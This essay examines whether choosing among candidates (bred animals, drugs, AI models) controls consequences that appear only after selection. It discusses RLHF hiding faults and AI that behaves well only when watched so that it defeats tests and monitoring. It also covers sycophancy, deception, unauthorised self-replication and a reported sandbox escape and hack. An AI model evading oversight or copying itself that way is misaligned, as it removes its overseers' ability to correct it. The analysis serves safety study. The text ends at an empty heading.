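# Consequences that surface only after a human has selected a candidate

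## Choosing among candidates as a means of control

Selection lets a person control a process by choosing among its products. The person compares several variants, keeps the one they prefer, and often starts the process again from that one. They do not need to know how the process works. Farmers bred animals and crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and a drug regulator can approve a medicine whose mechanism is unknown if patients in trials did well enough on it. Engineers choose between designs in this way, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) choose which of their trained models to release.

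People can choose among candidates only by what they have seen, and some effects of a breed, a drug or an AI model become known only after people adopt it. Whether selection also controls those effects is much less clear than the long success of breeding might suggest.

### Steering without understanding

Charles Darwin described how breeders work in the first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Nature supplies the variations, he wrote, and "man adds them up in certain directions useful to him". Breeders don't make the variations, and in Darwin's day they could not have said where they came from. Yet by Darwin's account, several eminent breeders had greatly changed their cattle and sheep within one lifetime. Sir John Sebright, who bred pigeons, used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for head and beak. Breeders have since come to select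 by calculation. For a single trait, such as milk yield, they rank the animals and breed from the top share. For several traits, they score each animal by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding up the results.

Chemists breed proteins in a similar way. Quanta Magazine's *The New Quest to Control Evolution* (2023) describes how Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, mutates a protein, measures how well each variant does a job such as metabolising sugar, then keeps the good variants and mutates those. Each round of measuring takes hours, whereas a cattle breeder waits years.

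The most basic version of the method runs on a computer. In evolutionary computation, a program holds a population of trial solutions, scores each with a formula called the fitness function, and builds the next generation from altered copies of the high scorers. But nobody can write such a formula for a pleasing picture or a comfortable hearing aid. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on letting a human user take the formula's place. Takagi calls the simplest form "simulated breeding", in which the user just picks some variants and passes over the others. Takagi describes the user as the black box, since the program has no model of the user's taste, but the user has no model of the program either.

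This line of work goes back to a program that Richard Dawkins introduced in 1986. As Bullock (2006) describes it, the user picks one of nine line drawings and then chooses again from nine random variants of it. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) extended the idea to three-dimensional plants. The program stores each plant as 21 numbers that govern traits such as branching and growth. It draws between 20 and 40 plants, and the user chooses one or two as parents. To produce offspring, it copies the parents' numbers, giving each number a fixed probability of being changed by a random amount. Sims found a probability of 0.2 useful, which changes about four of the 21 numbers in each offspring. The user usually has an acceptable plant after 5 to 20 rounds, without setting any of the numbers directly. Sims also bred pictures from mathematical formulas, which often took 10 to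 40 rounds, and remarks that users generally gave up trying to understand why a formula made a particular picture.

Choosing among candidates helps most when people lack the skill to do the job directly. In a comparison Takagi reports, people lit a computer-drawn figure with three virtual lights, either by hand or by picking among variants. Picking helped those with little or no experience of lighting design but did not significantly help experienced designers, because they already knew what they wanted and how to get it. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations before the user tires. Recent work makes it easier to produce the candidates and to judge them. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) keeps the human judge but generates the candidates with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*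 (2026) breeds virtual soft robots that move "adorably" or "weirdly" and uses a model that can interpret images and text to judge them, so the person's only part in the selection is to choose the adverb and the model.

AI companies, too, choose by results, because they cannot reliably work out from the billions of numbers inside a trained model how it will behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated its chatbot ChatGPT. Staff test many small changes separately, combine them into one updated model, and put that model through automated tests of ability, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and safety checks. They then run an A/B test, which gives the new and old versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Finally, the company either launches the new model or keeps the current one. It is disputed whether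 this kind of selection keeps AI under control. Boudry likens it to domestication in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that tests of outward behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

### Candidates, selectors and evidence

A *candidate* is one of several options from which a person chooses, such as a ram, a compound, a bridge design, a piece of code or a trained model. The *selector* is the person or body that makes the choice and has the power to refuse every candidate. For example, Anthropic said in its April 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview that a large increase in the model's capabilities had led it not to make the model generally available. It gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes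 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers' willingness to hold it back "when something looks wrong". If nothing looks wrong at the time of the choice, the power to refuse goes unused.

The *moment of selection* is when the selector adopts, approves or releases a candidate, and its effects on the world begin to build up. The line is slightly blurred because patients in a drug trial and users in an A/B test are exposed to the candidate earlier, but they are few compared with the people exposed afterwards.

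*Selection evidence* is everything the selector has observed about the candidates by that moment, including whatever the selector saw and then disregarded. Darwin drew the same boundary around the breeder. "Man can act only on external and visible characters", runs a line in the fourth chapter that Darwin Online shows unchanged through all six editions, whereas natural selection can act on every internal organ. (A modern breeder with a blood test or a genome sequence can see further in than Darwin's contemporaries could. The boundary has moved, and there still is one.)

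A *late consequence* is an effect of the chosen candidate that becomes visible only after the selection. The effect may start long before anyone can see it. For example, a drug might damage the liver from the first dose, but too slightly for doctors to detect until the drug is on sale. A late consequence can also be welcome, as when a drug turns out to help with a second disease.

### What it means to control an outcome

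A selector controls an outcome when the selector's preferences among outcomes reliably affect which one occurs. If Sebright's boast was true, he had this kind of control, because he would have bred a different feather if he had wanted one, and he could say beforehand how long it would take.

Controlling an outcome takes more than affecting it. Someone who picks a drug from a shelf blindfolded affects what happens to the patient, possibly a great deal, but what they want for the patient has no bearing on the result. Getting a good result once, by luck, is not control either.

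Quanta Magazine gives a stricter definition of control for biologists who want to steer evolution, as prediction plus engineering. Selection requires less. Sims's users could not predict what the next screen of plants would look like and did no engineering, but they still ended up with plants they liked. They relied on only one prediction, a safe one, that the plant they picked would keep looking the same. With a drug or an AI model, the matching prediction is that the candidate will remain as good as it seemed in testing, and that can be false. Quanta Magazine adds that, apart from the long history of artificial selection, existing efforts to control evolution cover only short periods.

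### A model with two terms

A small piece of arithmetic makes the difficulty exact. Let the full value of a candidate be

V = S + L

where S is the value of what shows by the moment of selection and L is the value of what shows later. Both are in the same units and both reflect the selector's own preferences, so L is negative when the late consequences are ones the selector would not want. The selector takes the candidate with the highest S. Suppose there are three.

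| Candidate | S (shows at selection) | L (shows later) | V (full value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −10 | −2 |
| B | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| C | 5 | +2 | 7 |

The selector takes A because 8 is the highest visible figure, and ends with −2. Either of the others would have given 7. Compared with B, A was 2 points better on what the selector could see and 11 points worse on what was hidden. If refusing all three is worth 0, refusing would also have beaten A, but the selector had no reason to refuse because every candidate appeared to be worth more than 0.

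The choice made a difference of nine points, but the selector's opinion of late consequences had no effect on which candidate was chosen. Suppose one selector does not care about late consequences and another minds them twice as much as the table assumes. For the first, A is the best of the three, at 8. For the second, A is worth −12 and C would be best, at 9. Both still take A, because they see the same column of S and follow the same rule. Their preferences about S do determine the result, since a selector who disliked whatever earned A its 8 would have picked something else. A single choice can therefore control a candidate's early effects and leave its late ones uncontrolled.

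The example uses numbers chosen to make the rule fail. If A's L were +3 instead of −10, the same rule would pick the best candidate. The formula V = S + L does not determine how often high S comes with low L, or whether selecting more strongly on S raises or lowers the expected value of the chosen candidate. Adding S and L is also a simplification, because a late harm can cut short the early benefit, as when a company withdraws a drug that was helping people. Real selectors can guess at L from experience with similar candidates, which the rule of taking the highest S does not allow for.

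In picture-breeding L is close to zero, because a picture has hardly any effects beyond how it looks. This is a large part of why the method works so well there, and a reason not to expect it to work as well for drugs or AI models. Even Sims's program had a slight gap of this kind, because users bred solid textures, such as marble, by judging previews on spheres and flat planes, and then applied them to objects of other shapes.

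### Unobservable, overlooked and underweighted effects

When a chosen candidate turns out badly, people tend to say the selector "missed" something. This can mean any of three failures, which call for different remedies.

An effect is *unobservable* if nothing the selector could have done by the time of selection would have revealed it. A trial that follows patients for one year cannot show a cancer that takes ten years to develop, however carefully doctors examine them. The selector could have learned of the cancer only by postponing the choice.

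An effect is *overlooked* if the selector could have observed it but nobody looked. Darwin remarks that hairless dogs have imperfect teeth, and warns that anyone who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly alter other parts of the animal unintentionally (Darwin Online). A buyer who picks a puppy for its bare skin might discover its imperfect teeth only a year later, although opening its mouth before choosing might have revealed them.

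An *underweighted* effect is one that was present in the selection evidence but was given too little weight by the selector. It is not strictly a late consequence, and in the model it belongs to S. Suppose the selector had seen A's harm of 10 before choosing, while the late effects of B and C stayed hidden. Counting the harm in full lowers A's score to −2, so the selector chooses B. If the selector counts only a fraction w of the harm, A scores 8 − 10w, which is still above B's 6 whenever w is less than one fifth. If w is one tenth, for example, A scores 7 and the selector still chooses it.

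OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o describes two of these failures. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company overlooked this because none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It also gave too little weight to a warning from some expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, and OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it, a decision the company later called wrong.

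The warning may have been less clear than it now seems. The testers did not name sycophancy, some were more worried about tone and style, and a remark that something feels off is easier to interpret once everyone knows what was wrong. The line between unobservable and overlooked effects also shifts, because a new test can mean that a selector should catch an effect this year that nobody could have seen last year. The distinction still matters when judging selection as a method after a bad outcome. Better testing would have caught an overlooked effect, and better judgement would have given an underweighted one its due weight, so neither counts for much against the method. Unobservable effects do count against it, because even a selector who makes no mistakes has to choose without knowing about them.

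A selector can miss a candidate's effects for three reasons. The effects may be delayed until after the selector has stopped watching. They may depend on context, appearing only with users or in settings unlike those in the test. They may also depend on scale, appearing only after very many uses or when many copies operate at the same time.

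## The argument that selection does not control later consequences

Missing an effect does not by itself cost a selector control. A shepherd whose new line of sheep turns out to go lame can return to the old line, and a company can replace a faulty program. To show that selection fails for late consequences, someone has to show both that the first choice cannot take them into account and that a second choice cannot put things right. The argument needs four premises:

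1. A choice steers outcomes only through differences that the selection evidence shows.
2. Some important effects do not show there.
3. The selector cannot dependably infer those effects from what does show.
4. Once the effects appear, reversal (withdrawing the candidate or restoring its predecessor) comes too late or costs too much.

Therefore selection alone does not preserve control over those effects.

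If premises 1 to 3 hold, the first choice does not account for certain effects, and premise 4 rules out repair. The word "alone" allows for other means of control, such as understanding how the candidate works or confining it where it can do little harm.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 also have to be true of the same effect. Suppose a drug causes a rash that no trial revealed and no chemist could have predicted, but the rash clears up when patients stop taking the drug. Doctors stay in control because they can reverse the effect. Or suppose a dam permanently floods a valley, but its builders knew it would and took that into account when they chose it. Finding a separate example for each premise therefore does not establish the conclusion.

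Much of the support for the premises comes from *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay by John Wentworth (2022), who researches AI alignment, or how to get AI to do what people intend. Wentworth observes that in most technical fields people try a design, see what goes wrong, and change it until it works, a process he calls the iterative design loop. He reasons that if the loop can make advanced AI safe, people will probably use it and survive, so anyone worried about AI should study cases where the loop fails. His cases come from petrol, gunpowder and office management as well as AI, and they support some of the premises much better than others.

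### Steering by visible differences

Premise 1 looks like a truism because a selector cannot respond to a difference they have not observed. Selection can still change things the selector has not observed. Breeders have changed genes, hormones and brains this way. Someone who keeps the gentlest puppies of each litter also selects whatever in a dog's brain makes it gentle.

But the breeder controls only the gentleness. Suppose two changes in the brain both make puppies gentle, and one also causes seizures at age six. The breeder would hate the seizures, but that doesn't affect which change spreads through the breed. If the breeder learns that the seizure-prone puppies have paler eyes, that dislike starts to affect which change spreads, because the breeder can see eye colour and infer the seizures from it. Premise 3 is about whether selectors can usually make such inferences.

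The same question arises when developers train AI. Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, asks whether a careful team could work step by step towards a fully corrigible AI, roughly one that accepts correction and shutdown and helps people find its flaws. Harms imagines trainers rewarding a system called Yunna for reporting schemes to the person in charge, and expects it to spend considerable effort searching its own mind for problems. Wentworth replied that training can reward Yunna for text that reads like the result of this search, but cannot reward the search itself apart from the text. If a fake report is easier to produce than an honest one, and the raters like it just as much, training does nothing to favour the honest one. Harms's imagined team also includes specialists who examine Yunna's internal workings. Their findings would give the team selection evidence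 beyond Yunna's words, but only about what the specialists managed to see.

Premise 1 has one exception. A selector can steer late consequences by refusing every candidate, which requires no evidence about how the candidates differ. The premise therefore holds only for choices among the candidates. However, such caution also excludes good candidates. In the earlier example, a selector who distrusted all unfamiliar candidates would have avoided A but also turned down B and C, which were both good.

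### Effects that stay out of the evidence

Everyone in this debate accepts that some effects escape every test. The doubtful word in premise 2 is "important", since a really large harm ought to be hard to miss. Wentworth considers this objection and grants that dead bodies draw attention, but he offers leaded petrol as a counterexample. By his account, the lead solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests of the fuel could not have revealed the harm. That would have taken a large-scale test lasting decades, which the public in effect went through. Lead made people more stupid and more aggressive, and harm of that kind is hard to notice even when it is widespread.

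This example supports premise 2 well. It supports premise 3 less well, because people had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, so a selector could have inferred some danger without waiting for decades of exposure. Its support for premise 4 is mixed, because governments eventually banned leaded petrol for cars, but only after several generations had breathed the fumes.

A selector can also make evidence unreliable by selecting on it. Wentworth imagines an executive at a software company who pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software starts to fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the executive keeps whichever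 changes lower the count, changes that hide errors will survive along with those that fix them.

Wentworth thinks the same thing happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce more of the kind of output that human judges like. He says RLHF will probably fix some problems but also favours faults that people systematically overlook, even in models not capable enough to plan deception. If that is right, the faults that remain after training are worse than a random sample of the original ones, because they are the ones human judges are bad at seeing. Wentworth does not estimate how many faults RLHF fixes for each one it hides, and how serious the problem is depends largely on that ratio.

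Selectors can respond to premise 2 by testing more. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, expect developers and regulators to do so. They argue that because AI has so many uses, testing and regulation will have to cover a great many applications and possible misuses, and each test will add its own pressure on which systems survive. But more testing helps only with effects that somebody thinks to test for. Boudry and Friederich contrast AI with nuclear reactors, whose regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. AI could cause a catastrophe in far more ways, and they accept that some of these are "not on our radar yet".

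### Inferring what the evidence does not show

In Wentworth's best-known example, someone asks a future language model to design a fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The generator works as promised. Its builder puts the plans online, and soon much of the world has cheap, clean power. The builder never thought to ask the model whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and asking would have revealed that it could. Eventually other people work this out, and by then anyone can make a thermonuclear warhead at home.

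The generator supports premise 2, because no test of it as a power source would reveal that it could be turned into a bomb. It supports premise 4 even better, since nobody can withdraw plans that are all over the internet. It does not support premise 3 at all, because the builder overlooked a danger that one question, or a routine check for military uses, would have revealed. Wentworth's point is that the design loop does not prompt anyone to ask that question, since people have no reason in the test results to look for a failure that didn't happen in testing. That is true, but people can also think of questions from their experience of other technologies, and whether a powerful new energy source could be a weapon is not an obscure question.

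His example of the medieval lord deals with this weakness. The lord is at war with someone whose technology is slightly more advanced. He watches his enemy run water through dung piled on a cloth over a hole, then mix coal and brimstone into what has collected below. The enemy is making gunpowder, but to the lord it looks no more dangerous than a shaman's ceremony. Suppose the lord has two AI advisers. One says the powder will explode, and the other says the ceremony lets people see distant places. He knows too little to judge between them, and hearing them debate would not help. He could try the recipe, but then he would be mixing explosives in his own yard by a procedure he does not understand, on the advice of an AI that may not be friendly.

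This example supports premise 3, because the lord has seen the whole process and even heard the correct answer, yet still cannot tell that it is correct. But the example depends on the experiment being dangerous, and somebody else could test the powder safely by throwing a pinch of it on a fire some way off. To make the premise secure, Wentworth would need an effect that does not appear in small quantities. The lord's case also gives little support to premise 4. He would learn what gunpowder is from one explosion, and he could act on that knowledge unless the explosion had already lost him the war.

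Hiring an expert is another possible answer to premise 3. Wentworth replies that people who know little about software cannot tell good software engineers from bad ones, and he thinks the same holds in most fields. A selector who cannot judge the candidates may be no better at judging the experts. He also quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on the limits of trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and see which ones work, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no quick way to check whether they have succeeded.

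Harms thinks inference can do better than this. He compares testing an AI with teaching algebra. A student who solves one equation might be guessing or cheating. If she then solves harder ones with the teacher out of the room and writes an essay on the principles of algebra, each success is further evidence that she understands it. Behaviour can reveal aims as well as skills. A beaver that builds dams over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water is probably trying to get rid of the sound. Harms grants that an advanced AI, unlike the beaver, might know it is being tested. His team would therefore run separate copies of Yunna in settings designed to make them feel unwatched. He accepts that this would never work perfectly, but argues that the results would still be evidence.

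Wentworth answers that people who measure something easy to observe in place of something hidden usually misunderstand how the two are related. He thinks they have only about a 50% chance of revising their opinion in the right direction, and advises them to ignore the measurement. This is too strong as a general rule, since algebra tests do predict who can do algebra. We know this because teachers could see how students who passed the tests did when they later used algebra. To predict late consequences, the selector needs earlier candidates that resemble the new one and whose late effects have already appeared. A cattle breeder has plenty of such cases, the lord has none, and the developer of an AI model with new abilities may have few that are close enough. Premise 3 is therefore quite plausible for new kinds of candidate and weak for familiar ones, though forecasting methods might narrow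 the difference.

### Choosing again after the harm appears

Most people who trust selection rely on being able to choose again, rather than on getting the first choice right. If this year's version causes unexpected harm, they can use that evidence when selecting next year's. Premise 4 is that this is not enough. Without it, the other three premises describe only a temporary loss of control.

Aviation is the obvious counterexample. Boudry and Friederich describe how flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because the industry investigated every accident thoroughly and regulators tightened the rules. They describe a similar history for nuclear power, although early critics had expected competition to make it more dangerous. In both industries, people learned from harm that earlier choices had failed to prevent. But people in aviation could learn from crashes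 because a crash destroys one aircraft and leaves the industry, its investigators and its regulators intact. We can infer little from this record about a candidate whose first serious failure is much larger, or one that people cannot stop using by the time it fails.

AI could become hard to withdraw in the second way. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it is often too late to select for better traits once people have released AI agents and come to depend on them. He compares this with the internet, which nobody can now shut down and redesign for security because too many people would have to agree at once. The comparison is fair but one-sided, since engineers have made many parts of the internet more secure without shutting it down. How often reversal works in practice is an empirical question. Selectors can make it more likely to work before they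 choose, for example by keeping the old version in working order.

### Feedback that partly works

Commenters on Wentworth's essay objected that he writes as if the design loop either works or fails. One pointed out that methods such as RLHF fix some problems and hide others. This commenter argued that possible worlds may vary in how well iteration works, with a threshold somewhere that separates survival from disaster. A method that fixes more than it hides could then move people across the threshold from disaster to survival. Another commenter added that fields differ in how soon they get feedback, how good it is and how many attempts they can make, and that people can sometimes restate a problem to make trial and error easier.

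The objection applies equally to the four premises, and some arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose that a harmful effect has a probability a of showing in the selection evidence. If it doesn't show, the selector infers it with probability b, and if that fails too, the selector reverses the choice in time with probability c. The probability that the effect does its full harm is

(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

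In the all-or-nothing form of the argument, a, b and c are all zero, so every such effect gets through. If each is one half, only one effect in eight gets through, so selection gives a fair amount of control over any single effect even though each of the three safeguards fails half the time.

That may still not be enough. If a candidate has 20 independent effects of this kind, the chance that at least one gets through is about 93%. If each safeguard works nine times in ten instead, the chance falls to about 2%. Imperfect safeguards can therefore be well worth improving, and how much they need to improve depends on how many harmful effects there are and how bad it would be to miss one. The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic, because an AI that behaved well whenever people were watching could defeat the tests, the inferences people draw from them,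 and the monitoring after release.

Harms makes a similar calculation, "thinking out loud", about whether careful iteration could succeed with Yunna. He estimates a 25% chance of disaster from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception, and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. The chance of escaping all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Unlike Wentworth, who is sure the plan would fail, Harms concludes that it probably would and that trying it would be reckless, but that nobody can know in advance that it must fail.

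In the comments on his essay, Wentworth argued that degrees matter less than his critics suppose. Companies already find and fix the faults that customers and engineers notice. He expects that this ordinary debugging will either be enough to make AI safe or fall so far short that even much more of it would not be enough. Extra work on RLHF would decide the outcome only in a narrow band between those two cases. He may be right that the band is narrow, but he bases the claim on a general expectation that people rarely hit or miss a target by a little, which his critics don't share. The part of the argument that survives is that selection gives less control over an effect the less visible the effect is, the harder it is to infer and the longer it takes to undo.

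### The dispute over breeding AI

The same disagreement appears in a debate about whether people are breeding AI as they bred dogs, and whether that should reassure anyone. Hendrycks began the debate by arguing that evolution by natural selection will shape AI even while humans nominally choose which systems to build. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits lead to more copies than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because they differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others.

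Hendrycks expects the result to be selfish AI, meaning AI that spreads at the expense of humans, whether or not it intends to. An agent that is willing to break the law when nobody will notice has more options than one that never breaks it, so companies that use the first will tend to beat companies that use the second. He sees little point in distinguishing this competition from deliberate breeding because, he argues, developers who must keep up with rivals will choose the more competitive system, largely regardless of what they would prefer in an ideal world.

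Boudry and Friederich answer that the distinction matters a great deal. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that test AI is thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Natural selection tends to favour selfishness because selfish creatures leave more offspring, but breeders can select for the opposite. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect selfish AI if humans continue to decide which systems have successors and want obedient ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AI which "goes feral", copying itself and competing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

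The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. They make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Unlike Boudry and Friederich, they think that breeding AI is dangerous too. The two sides disagree partly about late consequences, which can arise while humans still control every copy, and partly about AI that reproduces by itself.

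### Harm from AI that humans still breed

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object to the comparison with dogs mainly because breeders and AI developers select different traits. Breeders of animals and plants selected traits that do not affect people's ability to control reproduction, so people kept control, according to a figure caption in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Breeding cows for more milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. Developers, by contrast, select AI for cognitive capacity, and superior cognitive capacity lets humans control other species.

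In this argument, loss of control is linked to intelligence. The two tend to occur together, so selecting for intelligence also changes how controllable a model is. A developer who picks the model with the best test scores could therefore be picking the one that is hardest to control, and see no sign of it until later. The contrast with animals is slightly oversimplified, however. The institute also states that thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals *more* controllable, and some of that came from breeders choosing animals they could see were docile. Developers can try to select for controllable behaviour too, but it is hard to see in a model.

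In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades, and that these programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. Boudry argues that a drive to dominate does not simply come with intelligence. Someone has to program it, or it has to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. The example shows that a program can far exceed human ability in one domain without developing such a drive. But a chess program produces only chess moves, which cannot prevent a person from turning off the computer. An AI agent that writes code and corresponds with people can do things that affect its own supervision, and it could weaken that supervision during an ordinary task without any drive to dominate.

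Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that selection continues after a developer has made its choice. In a passage that Boudry quotes from their paper, they argue that a company may select for docility, but that platforms may then select for engagement or for getting past filters, and hostile users for the ability to attack. Open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, are easy to copy and modify. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from many separate, often unconscious decisions, and the breeds diverged. If anything, he says, a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AI will converge on a single selfish type. When bad actors breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible.

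Boudry is right that none of this is blind evolution, and that is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it does not help the developer who made the first choice. For that developer, whatever later users breed from the model is a late consequence, and it depends on preferences the developer does not share and may never learn about. No individual controls the outcome, even though humans collectively still control reproduction. In the tobacco example, too, people decided on every feature of the cigarette, and this did not protect smokers. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", and note that armies might breed AI to be lethal.

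Boudry's third rejoinder is that when a model appears to deceive people, its developer retrains it and selects against that behaviour in later releases, so deception gives a model no advantage. He cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who finds that successive models have scored better on tests of alignment. This is a good reply to premise 4 for behaviour that people notice, but it is less convincing for behaviour they don't. We would expect higher scores if models were becoming safer, but also if Wentworth is right that developers train away the visible part of each problem. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during official emissions tests, so the cars passed and then polluted more on the road. He adds that bad behaviour might also emerge long after testing, in an agent that had nothing to hide at the time but later gained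 power and found selfishness useful.

Boudry and Friederich find the deception argument close to circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. In his own essay, Boudry attributes the apparent deception of current language models to their training on human writing, which leads a model placed in a story about a rogue AI to continue the story. That explanation might be correct, but it gives a selector little reassurance. If a model misbehaves only in situations that resemble such a story, and no test includes one, the misbehaviour will first appear after release.

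Müller and colleagues published their reply in July 2026. They object that people can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. This is premise 2 applied to AI. They add that the trade-off developers face between utility and controllability makes the risk worse. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures to prevent it. They argue that since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

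In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people will probably have to judge AI by its surface, and that this is "not without risk". He replies that breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing the genetics behind the dogs they chose. This is correct, though their ignorance sometimes hurt them. Boudry and Friederich's joint paper mentions crops, particularly potatoes, that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A poisonous potato makes a limited number of people ill, and growers can stop planting it. Whether the history of breeding is reassuring therefore depends mostly on whether the worst AI failures will be as limited and as easy to undo.

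Boudry objects to precaution because refusing a technology also harms people. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. The cautious selector had the same problem with candidates B and C. Refusal does not use any knowledge of late consequences, so it rules out good candidates along with bad ones. Boudry allows that a narrower principle might apply to truly catastrophic and irreversible risks, where premise 4 is most secure.

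### AI that copies itself

A consequence can surface late even if nothing reproduces, as happened with leaded petrol. Self-replication adds a separate problem, because the selector loses the power to refuse. If an AI system copies itself without permission and the copies vary, the copies best at surviving will multiply, whatever people would have preferred. Efforts to remove them can make matters worse, because any imperfect control will favour the systems that can get round it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare such efforts with antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to spread.

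Boudry agrees with all of this and thinks that some AI will probably go feral one day, by accident or through malice. He disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how close that is and how bad it would be. They see current research "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well. Boudry counts this as breeding because humans chose the coding tests that determine which versions do well. He expects feral AI to lead to an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

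In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in a host computer to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but are concerned that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. A reader of Boudry's later essay raised a more recent incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, systems that humans had bred escaped supervision, which is some evidence against Boudry's picture of an AI population under "total domestication", although a temporary escape falls far short of generations of independent breeding.

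The two sides are closer on policy than the tone of their exchange suggests. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research statement calls for complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot enforce a distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until it can be measured. They propose checking each system for five properties: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist across instances, whether it has ways of varying, what pressures select among the variants, and how much access it has to the outside world. A system with all five could become a lineage, even if no single model in it is especially capable.

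Most of the proposed conditions for release, such as a ban on agents that acquire cloud computing for themselves, are aimed at that danger. Two would also help with a model that never copies itself. Developers would have to be able to revoke any variant they had released, and to pass shutdown tests, specified in advance, under conditions different from those used in training.

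## Effects that take longer to appear than the test lasts

The simplest reason an effect is missing from the selection evidence is that it appeared after observation ended, as the harm from leaded petrol did. If we know how quickly a harm appears, we can calculate how much of it a test of a given length will miss.

### How much a test of a given length can show

Let F(t) be the share of a candidate's eventual harm that has appeared by time t, rising from zero towards one. A harm appears when someone could first notice it, even if it began earlier. A test that observes the candidate for time T can show at most F(T) of the harm, and the remaining 1 − F(T) will be a late consequence if the selector adopts the candidate.

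Suppose a drug eventually makes some of its users ill, and the time until they fall ill follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years. This means that anyone who is going to fall ill, and has not done so yet, has the same chance of it in every year. Then

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/20)

and a two-year trial can show F(2), or about 9.5% of the harm. Half of the harm takes nearly 14 years to appear, and nine tenths takes 46. Now suppose instead that the illness has a minimum latency of 15 years, so nobody falls ill sooner than that. F(2) is then exactly zero, and so is F(14).

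Researchers often make a trial more sensitive by enrolling more people, and this works in only one of these two cases. If n people take the drug and it eventually harms a share p of them, the expected number of cases during the trial is

n × p × F(T)

With 1,000 people and a p of 1%, ten people will eventually fall ill, but under the exponential curve the expected number of cases during the two-year trial is only 0.95, and there is a 39% chance of seeing none. With 10,000 people, the expected number is 9.5, and the trial will almost certainly show some cases. Under the 15-year latency, F(T) is zero, so even a two-year trial of a million people would show no cases.

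Even in the exponential case, a larger trial cannot fully replace a longer one. The trial of 10,000 people would show nine or ten cases, and about 90 more would appear after it ended. A different drug might harm ten people in the first two years and nobody after that. The two trials would look almost the same, though one drug does ten times as much harm as the other, because neither trial has data from year three. To tell the drugs apart, the selector has to wait or know something about how each one causes harm.

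### The Comet

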